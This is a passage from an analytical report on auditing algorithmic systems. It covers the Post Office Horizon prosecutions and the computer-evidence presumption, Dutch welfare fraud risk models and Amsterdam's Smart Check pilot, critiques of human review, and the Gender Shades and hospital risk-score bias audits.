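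Judges could have provided another check by asking how the prosecution knew its figures were right. Lord Beamish, a Labour peer who has read many of the transcripts, told the Lords about June Tooby, a subpostmaster who used Capture and represented herself in court. She argued that the computer was wrong and explained why, but the judge dismissed her argument out of hand. Mason thinks the Post Office might have lost some cases if lawyers and judges had known more about electronic evidence.

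### The High Court judgment and the inquiry

Subpostmasters led by Alan Bates eventually sued the Post Office as a group. The Post Office spent more than £100 million of public money trying to stop them proving that Horizon was at fault. Mr Justice Fraser, the High Court judge, ordered the Post Office to disclose documents, many of which were incriminating. In December 2019 he concluded that software errors could have caused apparent shortfalls in branch accounts, without any theft or fraud. He also found that the original version of Horizon was "not remotely robust".

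The judgment established the doubt about Horizon that defendants had been unable to raise at their own trials, though it did not decide whether any particular subpostmaster was innocent. Horizon's faults had existed all along, but the claimants, unlike Misra, had a judge willing to order disclosure and enough money and legal help to use the documents. Mason points out that the financial risk had deterred other challenges.

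The public inquiry, chaired by the retired judge Sir Wyn Williams, published Volume 1 of its final report in July 2025, which covers the human cost of the scandal and the compensation schemes. Williams found that some Post Office employees, including senior ones, knew or should have known that the original Horizon could make errors. The Post Office still maintained that its data were always accurate. He also reported that at least 13 people may have killed themselves as a result of what happened to them.

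Even this inquiry could not question Jane MacLeod, who headed the Post Office's legal department from 2015 to 2019. She lives in Australia and declined to give oral evidence, and Williams had no adequate means of compelling her. The solicitors' regulator has since referred her to a disciplinary tribunal over her alleged failure to cooperate fully. At the end of November 2026, police were focusing on 15 suspects, according to headlines on NewsNow's *Horizon Scandal News*. Any criminal penalties would therefore come more than a decade after the Post Office's last prosecution.

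### Would a different rule have helped?

Critics of the presumption want the party that relies on a computer to show that the computer was reliable, which would mean producing its record of faults. Jo Hamilton, a former subpostmaster whom the Post Office wrongly prosecuted, says in Computer Weekly's *Government calls for expert views on computer evidence* that the prosecution should have to prove that the computer was working. Lord Arbuthnot adds that all software has bugs, so a legal presumption that it is reliable starts from a false premise.

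In a January 2025 press release, *Use of computer evidence in court to be interrogated*, the Ministry of Justice instead attributed the miscarriages of justice to "deliberate failures to properly interrogate and disclose evidence". It argued that no change to the presumption could protect defendants from a party that misleads the court, but accepted that a change could help defendants question computer evidence and put more onus on the side that supplies it.

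The presumption allowed the Post Office to say nothing about Horizon's reliability unless a defendant first found grounds to doubt it. If the Post Office had needed to produce the fault record to use Horizon's figures, it would have had to reveal the bugs or lie to the court about them. The ministry is right that a dishonest prosecutor can defeat any rule of evidence, but such a lie would have been a specific statement that an investigator could later check.

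The Capture cases give the ministry's argument more support. Section 69 was still in force in March 1998, but it did not prevent Aujla's conviction that month. One likely reason is that the courts had made the section easy to satisfy. In *R v Shephard*, the House of Lords, then the highest court, held that a witness familiar with a computer's operation could give the necessary proof without being a computer expert. A shop employee could do this for a till, but an employee who used an accounting program every day might know nothing about its hidden faults. Simply restoring section 69 could therefore lead to routine assurances from witnesses who do not know enough to give them.

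Solicitors Journal describes a more demanding rule proposed by Alistair Kelman, who wrote a guide to computer evidence. Computer evidence would come with a sworn statement in seven parts. An organisation would keep six parts ready as detailed internal audit reports, with a duty to keep them accurate, and would write the seventh for each case. This would shift the cost of proving reliability from defendants to the organisations that own the systems. But those organisations would be auditing themselves, and the Gujarat pollution trial suggests that their reports would be more believable if someone independent repeated some of the checks.

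Successive governments have objected to reform mainly because they fear it would cause delays. Almost every criminal case now involves a computer, and ministers fear that prosecutors would have to prove that each device worked. The Ministry of Justice has suggested limiting any reform to evidence that software generates, such as Horizon's accounts or the output of a fraud detection program. This would exempt text messages, photographs and breathalyser readouts, on the grounds that a device only captures or records them. The breathalyser is a doubtful example, since it calculates an alcohol level from a sensor reading and could do so incorrectly.

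Some other countries require more proof that digital evidence is reliable than England and Wales do. Lord Arbuthnot, drawing on a letter from the justice minister Baroness Levitt, told the Lords in March 2026 that France requires proof that digital evidence is reliable and unaltered, Germany requires formal tests of systems, and India has a strict statutory process for authenticating it. In Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026), he says that criminal justice in those countries has not stopped functioning. This weakens the claim that stricter rules are unworkable, though his brief summary does not show how thoroughly courts there test software in practice.

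### The reform in late 2026

In May 2022 the government said it intended to keep the presumption. A new government invited evidence on the subject from January to April 2025. In September 2026 the Ministry of Justice was still promising, on its web page, to publish a summary of the responses "in due course".

Members of the House of Lords tried to move faster by amending the Victims and Courts Bill. One proposal from the Labour peer Baroness Chakrabarti would have reinstated section 69. Her later version, Amendment 21, would have abolished the presumption and admitted computer evidence when nobody challenged it, when the court thought nobody reasonably could, or when the court was reasonably satisfied that it was reliable. That wording partly answers the objection about delay, because prosecutors would not have to prove the reliability of evidence that nobody disputed.

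Baroness Levitt told peers in February 2026 that the government was still evaluating the evidence and wanted to avoid unintended consequences. By the March debate, Lord Arbuthnot had met her and had the impression that she was determined to act through the Criminal Procedure Rules, which govern how criminal courts conduct cases, rather than through the bill. Chakrabarti withdrew the amendment on 10 March, saying that the "devil will be in the detail" of the rules and of new guidance for prosecutors. Arbuthnot accepted that this might be the right route but complained that it left the presumption in place.

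The Criminal Procedure Rules may not be able to do much about the presumption. The Criminal Procedure Rule Committee's *1 May 2026 agenda* included an item on computer evidence, but its stated purpose was to encourage compliance with the existing statutory conditions for admissibility. The committee's *12 June 2026 minutes* record its agreement that the rules could not determine whether expert evidence was admissible, because that remained a matter for the common law. The presumption about computers is also common law, so the same limit probably applies. New rules could require a party to give earlier notice of computer evidence or more information about it, but abolishing the presumption would probably take an act of Parliament or a decision by a senior court.

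The government is also working on disclosure, whose failure the Ministry of Justice blames for the scandal. In January 2026 ministers committed to modernising the disclosure of evidence in criminal cases (UK Parliament, *Update on the Government Response to Part One of the Independent Review*, 2026), and in July they sent their response to the review to Parliament's Justice Committee. Better disclosure would help a defendant like Misra only if it covered the fault records of the system that produced the evidence and she could afford an expert to interpret them.

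## Dutch welfare fraud scoring, before and after outside checks

In the Horizon cases, prosecutors used a computer's figures as evidence of theft. Software had a smaller role in the Dutch childcare benefits scandal. It selected applications for an official to check and decide on. The government still wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud. The Dutch state auditor later began to inspect government algorithms, and the city of Amsterdam tried to build a fair model for a similar task.

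### The childcare benefits scandal

Parents in the Netherlands can claim a childcare allowance from a benefits office called Toeslagen. From April 2013 to November 2019, when it was part of the tax authority, the office ran a risk classification model every month on new applications and changes to existing ones. The Dutch data protection authority described the model in *Besluit tot boeteoplegging* (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, 2021), its decision to fine the finance minister. A self-learning algorithm used dozens of indicators, such as the number of children, to estimate how likely an application was to be incorrect. The 100 childcare applications with the highest scores each month went to an official. That number is hard to reconcile with the more than 300 a month implied by a later government count of about 26,000 childcare applications in total.

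From at least March 2016 until October 2018, one indicator was whether the applicant was Dutch. The model did not distinguish between foreign nationalities and treated people with dual nationality as Dutch. Being foreign could never trigger a check by itself, but it could raise the score of someone with other risk indicators. The authority ruled that this use of nationality was unlawful and discriminatory. Foreigners who live in the country lawfully can also receive the allowance, so the office could have used a more accurate indicator that combined nationality with residence status.

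Removing that indicator would not have removed nationality from the model. In a letter to parliament, the junior finance minister (Staatssecretaris van Financiën, 2022) acknowledged that another indicator, the age of a person's citizen service number, was linked to nationality. The office had included it to estimate how long someone had been in the country. Staff also looked up people's nationalities, including second nationalities, when investigating organised fraud. In 2014, after one fraud signal, they searched for everyone with Ghanaian nationality who had applied for a benefit since the start of 2013. The search returned 6,074 people who had claimed the childcare allowance.

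Amnesty International reported in *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) that the official who reviewed a high-scoring application received no explanation of the score. The official could request documents and compare the claim with the law, but could not see whether nationality had contributed to the selection. Payment of a new claim stopped until the review ended. Until the end of 2019, the office also applied the rules very strictly. If some information was missing, or a parent had not paid a small part of their own contribution, the official could stop the allowance and demand back what the parent had already received.

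Nearly 35,000 parents, most of them migrants or the children of migrants, were falsely accused of fraud over six years, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). Many families went into debt, and the government resigned over the scandal in January 2021.

The model was probably not the main way these parents came under suspicion. *Resultaten van het onderzoek naar de gevolgen van de handmatige behandeling* (2024), a study by the benefits office, examined what happened to the people the model selected. The model had picked out almost 93,000 applications for childcare and rent allowances, from more than 80,000 people, and officials reduced or stopped 60 to 70% of the allowances. But only about 5,500 of those people were also officially recognised as victims of the scandal.

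The office also compared 600 childcare files that the model had selected with 600 from a separate check on large claims, and found no sign that officials had treated the first group more harshly. When parents did not fully answer a request for documents, officials sent a reminder in 71 of 221 cases in the first group and 14 of 197 in the second. Otherwise, they cut the benefit without a reminder. This is a weak defence of the model, because officials were strict with almost anyone they checked, so the choice of whom to check mattered more. The model most often selected people who were single, had low incomes or lacked Dutch nationality. The study did not consider whether they should have been selected.

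### The regulator's fines

In April 2017 the data protection authority received a tip about the use of dual nationality, and it published its findings in July 2020. By then the office had stopped using the nationality indicator and had not run the model for months. In November 2021 the authority fined the minister €2.75 million for the indicator, the nationality searches and the needless storage of second nationalities. The minister did not dispute the findings.

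A second fine, of €3.7 million, followed in April 2022 for a blacklist of 270,000 suspected fraudsters (DutchNews, 2022). Andre Walter, a lawyer at Pinsent Masons, questioned how much such fines mean when taxpayers fund them and the money returns to the state budget. The political consequences were much more serious, but they came too late to help the families.

The authority's investigation was still valuable, because the ministry's own account was unreliable. In December 2021 the ministry told parliament that a team investigating group fraud had not used the model's scores. After questions from journalists, it looked again and found that the scores had reached that team and had also helped select addresses for inspections by other agencies.

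### The Court of Audit examines nine algorithms

The Netherlands Court of Audit examines how central government spends money and carries out policy, and reports to parliament. *Understanding algorithms* (Netherlands Court of Audit, 2021) presents its framework for auditing government algorithms, which covers who is responsible for the algorithm, the quality of the model and its data, privacy, computer security and ethics. The government had no such set of basic requirements of its own.

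The Netherlands Court of Audit concluded that predictive and prescriptive algorithms had so far had limited impact on private citizens. It published this conclusion less than two weeks after the government resigned over the childcare scandal. One possible explanation is that the benefits office had already retired its risk model, so a survey of current systems would have missed it.

The following year the auditors applied the framework to nine algorithms in use, which they chose using a risk analysis (*An Audit of 9 Algorithms used by the Dutch Government*, Netherlands Court of Audit, 2022). Some did simple jobs, such as finding the right address for a traffic fine or checking whether a foreigner was already registered. Others automated part of a decision, for instance on housing benefit. Only three met all the basic requirements, according to the Court's summary, *Audit of 9 government algorithms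 finds 6 do not meet basic requirements* (2022).

Typical failings were poor control over an algorithm's performance, missing checks for bias, and weak protection against leaks and unauthorised access. The police had not checked their crime prediction system for bias. The passport agency used a supplier's software to assess photographs and could not verify for itself that the software worked correctly.

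The auditors looked for risky systems, so the two-thirds failure rate can't be generalised to all Dutch government algorithms. An algorithm can also pass and still treat people unfairly, because much of the framework concerns an organisation's controls. Michael Power's objection to auditing paperwork applies here, although the required check for bias at least concerns results. The Court also warned that abandoning an algorithm has drawbacks. When the Social Insurance Bank stopped using one to assess applications for personal care budgets, its staff had more manual work and received fewer warnings of possible misuse.

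The Court can publish a failing result but can't order an agency to fix the problem, and later checks suggest that progress was slow. In October 2024 it reported that the government was using or had tested 433 AI systems and had not properly assessed the risks of about half of them. Only 5% were in the public register of algorithms (DutchNews, *Government use of AI unregulated and open to risk*, 2024). A few months earlier, the data protection authority had complained that "very little has changed" since the childcare scandal (DutchNews, *Government still using discriminatory algorithms to collect data*, 2024). In 2025 an investigation by the accounting firm KPMG led the ministry to conclude that the use of another tax authority risk model had broken privacy and security rules (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, *Onderzoek naar RAM en de 'met RAM vergelijkbare systemen'*, 2025).

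### How Amsterdam built Smart Check

Amsterdam began designing Smart Check, a model for screening welfare applications, in 2019. Under the existing system, a caseworker read each application and sent suspicious ones to investigators, who could demand bank records, summon the applicant or visit their home unannounced. More than half of these investigations found no wrongdoing. The city wanted Smart Check to send investigators fewer applications, with errors in a larger share of them.

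The newsrooms Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and Trouw investigated the project and published their findings in 2025. Most of the technical detail comes from Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*.

The city chose an explainable boosting machine, which calculates a separate contribution from each characteristic and adds them up, so that staff can see what raised a score. Smart Check used 15 characteristics, including an applicant's assets, previous benefits and number of registered addresses. It left out gender, nationality and age, as well as postcodes, which can reveal ethnicity indirectly. The city sent any application with a score above 0.56 for further investigation.

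The training data came from about 3,400 past investigations. If investigators had been too quick to find fault with one group, the model could learn to do the same. The data also differed from the applications the model would later score. More than half of the training cases were labelled "investigation worthy", whereas caseworkers had flagged only about 7% of the wider population.

The consulting firm Deloitte, the city's data protection officer and its personal data commission reviewed and approved the plan, but the Participation Council, a 15-member advisory body that included benefit recipients, did not approve it. The council's criticism persuaded the city to use fewer characteristics and drop age, but in March 2022 the council asked the city to abandon the experiment. It argued that only about 3% of applications were fraudulent, so running everyone through such a model was disproportionate.

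### Choosing a measure of fairness

Before it could test for bias, the city had to decide what to measure. The results for its first model show how much the choice matters:

| Measure | What it counts | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical parity | Flagged applicants, as a share of the whole group | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| False positive share | Wrongly flagged applicants, as a share of the whole group | 13.7% | 17.7% |
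| False positive rate | Wrongly flagged applicants, as a share of those who needed no investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| False discovery rate | Wrongly flagged applicants, as a share of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

Non-Dutch applicants did worse on the first three measures and Dutch applicants did worse on the last. The percentages imply that about 60% of the non-Dutch applicants in this dataset were labelled as needing investigation, compared with 47% of the Dutch. When groups differ in this way, an imperfect model generally can't produce equal results for them on every measure. The calculation also depends on the labels being correct, though the city admitted that they relied on subjective judgement.

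Amsterdam chose the false positive share because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. It then ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022 and had experts re-examine the flagged ones, with no consequences for the applicants. The model was 30% more likely to wrongly flag people without Dutch citizenship than Dutch citizens, and almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one. It also wrongly flagged men more often than women. The city also checked its caseworkers and found that they made more of these mistakes with women and Dutch nationals.

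To correct the model, the data scientists reweighted its training data. Among past cases that had deserved investigation, they gave more weight to people with Western nationalities and less to people with non-Western ones. Among cases that had not deserved it, they did the reverse. This weakened the statistical link between nationality and suspicion, and the gap in false positives between Western and non-Western applicants almost disappeared. But the team did not correct the gap between men and women, and the reweighting made the model less fair to full-time parents.

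### The pilot

The city ran nearly 1,600 real applications through the corrected model in 2023. The pilot ran from June to August according to Lighthouse Reports, but from April to July according to *Researchworthiness*, the city's entry in the Algorithm Register. The bias had reversed. Women were 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants were more likely to be wrongly flagged than non-Dutch ones. The model also increased the number of investigations, and it was hardly better than caseworkers at finding applications that deserved investigation.

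The model probably prompted too many investigations because more than half the cases in its training data were suspicious, which tends to make a model overestimate the number of suspicious cases elsewhere. Lighthouse Reports thinks a higher threshold would have fixed this. The reversal of the bias is harder to explain. Chance may have contributed, since a pilot of this size contains few wrongly flagged people in each group, but the city had no good reason to assume that it did.

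The accounts also differ on whether caseworkers screened the same applications in parallel. The joint article republished by the Pulitzer Center describes a parallel review, but Lighthouse Reports says the model fully replaced the first screening. If Lighthouse Reports is right, the city could compare the pilot only with its earlier figures for caseworkers.

Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official responsible for social affairs, stopped the pilot in late November 2023. He later told the council that he would have found it very hard to justify an algorithm with "enormous bias". Some of the team had wanted another year to improve it. The city estimated the cost at €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

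Outsiders could check this story because Amsterdam released its code, its documentation and several versions of the model. Privacy law prevented the city from releasing applicants' records, so Lighthouse Reports wrote tests for city staff to run and received only the totals. In *The Limits of Ethical AI*, the newsroom says this arrangement was, to its knowledge, a first. The arrangement is a useful compromise between privacy and access, but the auditor has to trust the organization being audited to run the tests honestly. The city also could not exactly reproduce some of its own earlier results.

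The public register was much less informative. Amsterdam's entry, last changed in September 2025, marks Smart Check as out of use but still includes the claims that the model assesses applications better than staff and treats most groups more equally. Both claims date from before the pilot, and the pilot's results contradict them.

### Did oversight work, or was the task unsuitable?

Smart Check can be read as a success for oversight, because the city looked for bias, tested the model on a limited number of people and stopped when the results were bad. The benefits office had done none of this with the risk model it used for more than six years. A parliamentary inquiry found in 2024 that the model had no statistical correction for bias.

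However, the reviewers who approved Smart Check did not prevent the failure. The city's own staff found it by measuring what the model did, which makes this mainly a first-party audit. The result mattered because Groot Wassink had the authority to end the project and expected to answer to the council for it. The Amsterdam case is therefore better evidence for live testing and political accountability than for advance approval by consultants.

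Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who informally advised the city, thinks it should never have tried. Even if a model treats migrants fairly overall, he argues, it may be unfair to migrant women, or to migrant women in certain neighbourhoods, and the smaller the group, the harder the bias is to detect. He also objects in principle to using data about past behaviour to judge what citizens will do. He would prefer an algorithm that finds people who are entitled to welfare but haven't applied. Harry Bodaar, a welfare policy adviser to the city, now partly agrees with de Zwart, saying it may be too early to use AI for this purpose.

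Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on Smart Check, points out that Amsterdam went back to using caseworkers after its own analysis had found their decisions biased. The city promised a report on that bias but has postponed it several times. De Zwart's point about small groups applies to caseworkers too, and their reasoning is harder to test than a model's.

The pilot is a strong argument against this model, which brought new biases without being clearly better at finding errors, but it doesn't show that every such model would fail. Whether a city should profile welfare applicants at all is partly a question of values, and the people affected may not accept it even with safeguards. In research on benefit recipients described in the Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged*, a hypothetical right of appeal increased trust in AI only slightly. Algorithm Audit, a Dutch organisation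 that reviews such systems for ministries, holds that governments may profile welfare recipients, but only under strict conditions and without using characteristics such as gender.

### Ben Green's critique of human review

Both the benefits office and Amsterdam emphasised that a person made the final decision. Amsterdam had one employee check whether a flagged application deserved investigation, a second investigate it and a third decide. It also trained staff to avoid automation bias, the tendency to trust a computer's output too readily.

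Ben Green, who studies government use of algorithms, argues that such arrangements give weak protection. His paper *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) reviews 41 policies that call for human oversight. Some restrict decisions made solely by a machine, some require that staff remain free to disagree with it, and some require "meaningful" human involvement. All of them assume that people can recognise and correct an algorithm's mistakes, but Green argues that the evidence is against this. People often defer to bad advice from a computer, and when they override the computer, they frequently make the result worse.

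In an online experiment by Green and the computer scientist Yiling Chen, participants predicted whether criminal defendants would reoffend or miss court if released. Those who saw an algorithm's risk score predicted less accurately than the algorithm alone, and they could not judge how accurate the algorithm was. Seeing the scores also led them to raise their estimates of risk more for Black defendants than for white ones. The participants were members of the public, so trained caseworkers might do better. Green's second objection, which doesn't depend on the reviewers' skill, is that a promise of human review can make a faulty system look acceptable and lets the agency and the vendor shift the blame to whoever signed the decision.

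The Dutch cases support much of this. Officials at the benefits office checked whether a flagged claim met the rules, but not whether the model should have flagged it. In Amsterdam, staff could clear an innocent applicant, but the city found the bias against women only when it counted errors across all the files.

Green would move the main safeguard to an earlier stage. An agency would first have to show that an algorithm suits the task and produce evidence that its proposed form of human review works. The public or its representatives would then have to approve the plan before the agency could use the system. Amsterdam did much of the work of justifying Smart Check but little to seek public approval. It told city councillors about the system only in March 2023, the month the pilot was due to begin, and did not give them a vote.

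## Two audits by researchers: face analysis and a hospital risk score

Amsterdam ran most of the tests on its own model. Outside researchers can also audit an organisation's software, but what they find out depends on what they can see. In two American audits of commercial products, the 2018 team saw only the labels that face analysis software returned, while the 2019 team had the patient records behind a score that hospitals use to choose people for extra care.

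### Three face classifiers from the outside

A gender classifier is a program that labels the face in a photograph as female or male. In 2017 Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ sold such classifiers online as part of larger sets of face analysis tools. The companies' documentation contained no accuracy figures on existing gender benchmarks and did not mention the training data. In *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) measured whether the classifiers worked equally well for different groups of people.

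They first needed a suitable benchmark, a fixed set of test cases with known answers. In IJB-A, a face benchmark that a US government agency released in 2015, only 4.4% of the people were women with darker skin. A classifier could mislabel them all and still be right about more than 95% of the set.

Buolamwini and Gebru therefore built their own from the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. These countries ranked highly for the share of women in parliament and together covered a wide range of skin types. Three people, including both authors, labelled the portraits, and a dermatologist settled each person's skin type on the six-step Fitzpatrick scale, which dermatologists also use to assess the risk of skin cancer. The researchers counted the three lightest types as "lighter" and the other three as "darker". They preferred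 skin type to race because racial categories differ between countries and include people who look very different from one another. They determined each person's sex from names, titles and appearance. They used only two sex labels because the classifiers did, and acknowledged that this leaves out transgender identities. Darker-skinned women made up 21.3% of the people in the finished benchmark.

The researchers did not need any company's permission, because the portraits were on government websites under licences that allowed reuse and the companies let outsiders submit photographs to their classifiers. This black-box access was enough to count mistakes. Gebru worked at Microsoft Research at the time, so the audit was not fully independent of Microsoft, but other researchers could repeat it with the same portraits.

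The tests took place in April and May 2017 and produced these error rates:

| Company | Everyone | Darker-skinned women | Darker-skinned men | Lighter-skinned women | Lighter-skinned men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 6.3% | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| Face++ | 10.0% | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% |
| IBM | 12.1% | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% |

All three classifiers did worst on darker-skinned women, but the overall figures don't show this. Microsoft's classifier was right about 93.7% of the people in the benchmark, yet it mislabeled 20.8% of the darker-skinned women. Since they made up 21.3% of the benchmark, those mistakes amount to about 4.4% of all the faces, or roughly 70% of Microsoft's errors. Looking at sex or skin type alone would also have missed part of the problem. Face++ had an error rate of 16.5% for darker-skinned people in general, but it made hardly any mistakes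 with darker-skinned men.

The paper defines the error rate as one minus the positive predictive value, which usually means the share of a given label, such as "female", that is wrong. But its figures make more sense as the share of people in each group whom the software mislabelled, because the four groups' rates, weighted by group size, add up to the overall rate.

Differences between the photographs might have explained the gap, because the European portraits tended to have higher resolution and less variation in pose. The researchers tested this by looking separately at the 437 South African politicians, a group with consistent portraits and a mix of lighter and darker skin. Microsoft's classifier mislabelled 23.8% of the darker-skinned women in this group and nobody else. Picture quality therefore can't fully account for the difference, though only 91 of the South Africans had lighter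 skin.

Buolamwini and Gebru could not establish the cause. They suggest that skin colour might not be fully responsible, since darker skin may go together with facial shapes or ways of presenting gender that were rarer in the training data. They could not check this without access to those data. They also could not test how changing the threshold for choosing "female" over "male" would affect the errors, because the companies did not let users adjust it.

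The audit also tested only how well the software labelled faces by gender. Matching a face to a name is a different task, so these figures do not measure how often police face recognition software picks out the wrong person. But the portraits were an easy test, with neutral or smiling faces in steady light, and Buolamwini and Gebru expected higher error rates on ordinary photographs.

### The retest in 2018

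In August 2018, Raji and Buolamwini tested the three companies' current classifiers on the same portraits for *Actionable Auditing* (2019). All three companies had released new versions within seven months of the original audit. The error rate for darker-skinned women had fallen by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points, depending on the company, and the overall error rate by 5.72 to 8.3 points. All three had also narrowed the gaps in error rates between men and women and between people with lighter and darker skin.

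The researchers also tested two companies that the first audit had left out. Amazon's classifier had an error rate of 8.66% overall and 31.37% for darker-skinned women. The figures for Kairos, a smaller face recognition company, were 6.60% and 22.50%. More than a year after the original tests, both companies' error rates for darker-skinned women were similar to those of the first three companies in 2017.

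This suggests that naming companies in public made them improve, but it is far from a controlled experiment. Nobody had tested Amazon or Kairos on these portraits in 2017, so they might have been improving too, from a worse starting point. The three companies in the first audit might have been planning new versions anyway. According to a commentary in Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, the retest does not prove that the audit caused the changes. But the commentary also includes more direct evidence. After the audit, Microsoft described in a blog post how it had changed its training data and testing practices so that its software would perform comparably across skin tones and genders.

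A second problem is that the companies already knew about the benchmark used in the retest. A company could have tuned its software for this kind of official portrait without improving it as much for everyday photographs. A test with new faces would have been better evidence of general improvement. Still, the retest showed that much lower error rates were technically possible, which makes it harder for other companies to argue that the gap is unavoidable.

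### A hospital score that predicted cost

American hospitals run "high-risk care management" programmes for patients with complicated illnesses. The programmes provide dedicated nurses, more appointments with primary care doctors, and better coordination between the people treating each patient. Because the programmes are expensive, hospitals use commercial software to choose the patients. By industry estimates, such software scores about 200 million people in the United States every year.

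Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, studied one of the most widely used of these tools, without naming its maker. It worked in three steps:

1. The software took a patient's insurance claims from the past year, including age, sex, diagnoses, treatments, medication and costs. It did not use race.
2. It predicted how much the patient's medical care would cost in the following year. The hospital treated this prediction as a measure of how much care the patient needed.
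3. The hospital ranked patients by score. It automatically identified those above the 97th percentile for the programme, and asked primary care doctors to consider anyone above the 55th.

The researchers worked with a large academic hospital and studied 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients from 2013 to 2015. They had the inputs to each score, the score itself and the quantity it was designed to predict, and they could link each patient to later medical bills, diagnoses and test results. They got this unusual access to a commercial product through the hospital, one of the maker's customers. The maker played no part in the study until the analysis was complete.

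If the score measured need equally well for Black and White patients, those with the same score should be about equally sick. Obermeyer and colleagues checked this by counting each patient's active chronic conditions, such as diabetes or kidney failure. At the 97th percentile, the cut-off for automatic selection, Black patients had an average of 4.8 conditions, about 26% more than the White patients' average of 3.8. A Black patient only as sick as those White patients would probably have scored lower and missed the cut-off.

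Blood tests and other measurements supported this finding. At the same score, Black patients had higher blood pressure, more severe diabetes, worse kidney function, more anaemia and higher cholesterol. These measurements matter because a count of diagnoses depends partly on who sees a doctor.

The software was nevertheless good at predicting costs, which is what its maker designed it to do. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 a year and White patients $4,995. Among the 5% with the highest scores, the figures were $35,541 and $34,059. An audit that checked only whether the score predicted costs equally well for both groups would have found little wrong. The same test of fairness gave opposite answers for cost and for health, so the verdict depended on what the auditors compared the score with, whereas in the Amsterdam case it depended on which measure of fairness the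 city chose.

This happened because hospitals and doctors spent less on Black patients than on equally sick White patients. Across the whole sample, Black patients had an average of 1.90 active chronic conditions and White patients 1.20, a difference of 58%, but Black patients' medical costs were only 12% higher ($8,442 against $7,540). Among patients with the same number of conditions, Black patients' costs were $1,801 lower per year, and among those with the same specific illnesses, they were still $1,144 lower. Black patients had lower costs for inpatient surgery and specialists, but higher costs for emergency visits and dialysis. A model that predicts costs accurately will therefore underestimate how sick Black patients are, even if it has no information about race.

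The records did not show why spending was lower. Everyone in the study had insurance, but Obermeyer and colleagues cite research on other possible causes, including difficulties with transport, work and childcare, discrimination by doctors, and lower trust in the health system. In one trial, Black patients were more likely to accept recommended preventive care when their doctor was also Black.

### Changing what the score predicts

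To see whether the choice of cost was responsible, the researchers built three new models. They trained all three in the same way on two-thirds of the data and tested them on the remaining third, and again left out race. Only the quantity that each model predicted was different. For each model, they then looked at the patients above the 97th percentile:

| What the model predicted | Black share of the highest-risk group | Group's share of all medical costs | Group's share of all active chronic conditions |
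|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Number of active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Switching the model's prediction target from total cost to chronic conditions nearly doubled the Black share of the group. It also made the model worse at finding expensive patients and better at finding sick ones. The hospital would have to decide which of these patients the programme is meant to find, which is not a technical problem.

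In a separate simulation in the same paper, the researchers replaced healthier White patients just above the cut-off in the original software's ranking with sicker Black patients just below it, until patients on both sides were equally sick. This raised the Black share of patients above the cut-off from 17.7% to 46.5%. The simulation helps measure the size of the bias, but it relied on knowing how sick each patient turned out to be. A hospital has to choose patients before it knows that, so the 26.7% figure is a better guide to what a repaired model might achieve.

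In proposing this repair, the researchers assume, as the hospitals do, that the patients with the greatest needs benefit most from extra care. If some very sick patients gain little from a dedicated nurse, a score based on illness could also select the wrong people. Counting chronic conditions can also miss illness, because patients need to see a doctor to get a diagnosis. Black patients in the sample made fewer outpatient visits than White patients, so their recorded conditions may understate their illness. If so, the true bias is larger than the estimate, and some of it remains in the new model.

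The study also measured how much human review helped. The hospital's software only shortlisted patients, and doctors had a large say in who joined the programme. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. The figure would have been 18.3% if the hospital had picked patients at random from those with similar scores, and 29.2% if it had enrolled the same number of patients but chosen those with the worst predicted health. Doctors corrected only a small part of the bias, which fits Ben Green's doubts about relying on human reviewers to catch an algorithm's mistakes. The doctors may have had good reasons for some of their choices, because factors such as where a patient lived also affected eligibility.

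### What outputs and data can each reveal

The two audits used different kinds of access, and neither method would have worked well in the other case. Economists test employers by sending them fictitious résumés. If an outsider had tested the hospital score in the same way, with two invented patients who differed only in race, both would have received the same score because race was not an input, and the software would have looked fair. Kusner and Loftus (2020) argue in *The long road to fairer algorithms* that such tests can underestimate the effects of discrimination, because few aspects of it are as easy to vary as a name on a form.

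An outsider with a large set of real scores might have noticed that the software selected Black and White patients at different rates, but this alone would not have shown a bias. Black patients made up 17.7% of the original software's highest-risk group but only about 12% of the whole sample, which might have suggested that the software favoured them. The researchers found the bias against Black patients only when they compared the scores with medical records.

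Face classifiers are easier to audit from the outside than predictions about future health, because the auditor knows who is in each portrait and can check the label immediately. For a health prediction, the auditor has to wait for the outcome or find records of it, and has to decide what counts as a correct answer.

Buolamwini and Gebru had only the outputs, so they could show that the errors differed between groups, but not why. Obermeyer and colleagues had the underlying data, so they could trace the problem to one design choice and test a replacement without examining the model's internals. It was more useful to know what the model was built to predict and what later happened to the patients. This matters when auditors negotiate over access, because a company might hand over a model's code but withhold the records needed to check whether it works.

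The hospital audit is hard to repeat because it used confidential patient records, which the researchers could not publish. They released their code and an artificial dataset with similar properties, so others can check the method but not the original finding. By contrast, anyone with the parliamentary portraits can repeat the face audit.

### Publicity, cooperation and their limits

For face analysis, the pressure to improve came mainly from publicity. The audit named the companies and ranked their products on a simple test, and a customer could easily understand a one-in-three error rate. The companies had their own training data, so they could repair their software without help from the auditors.

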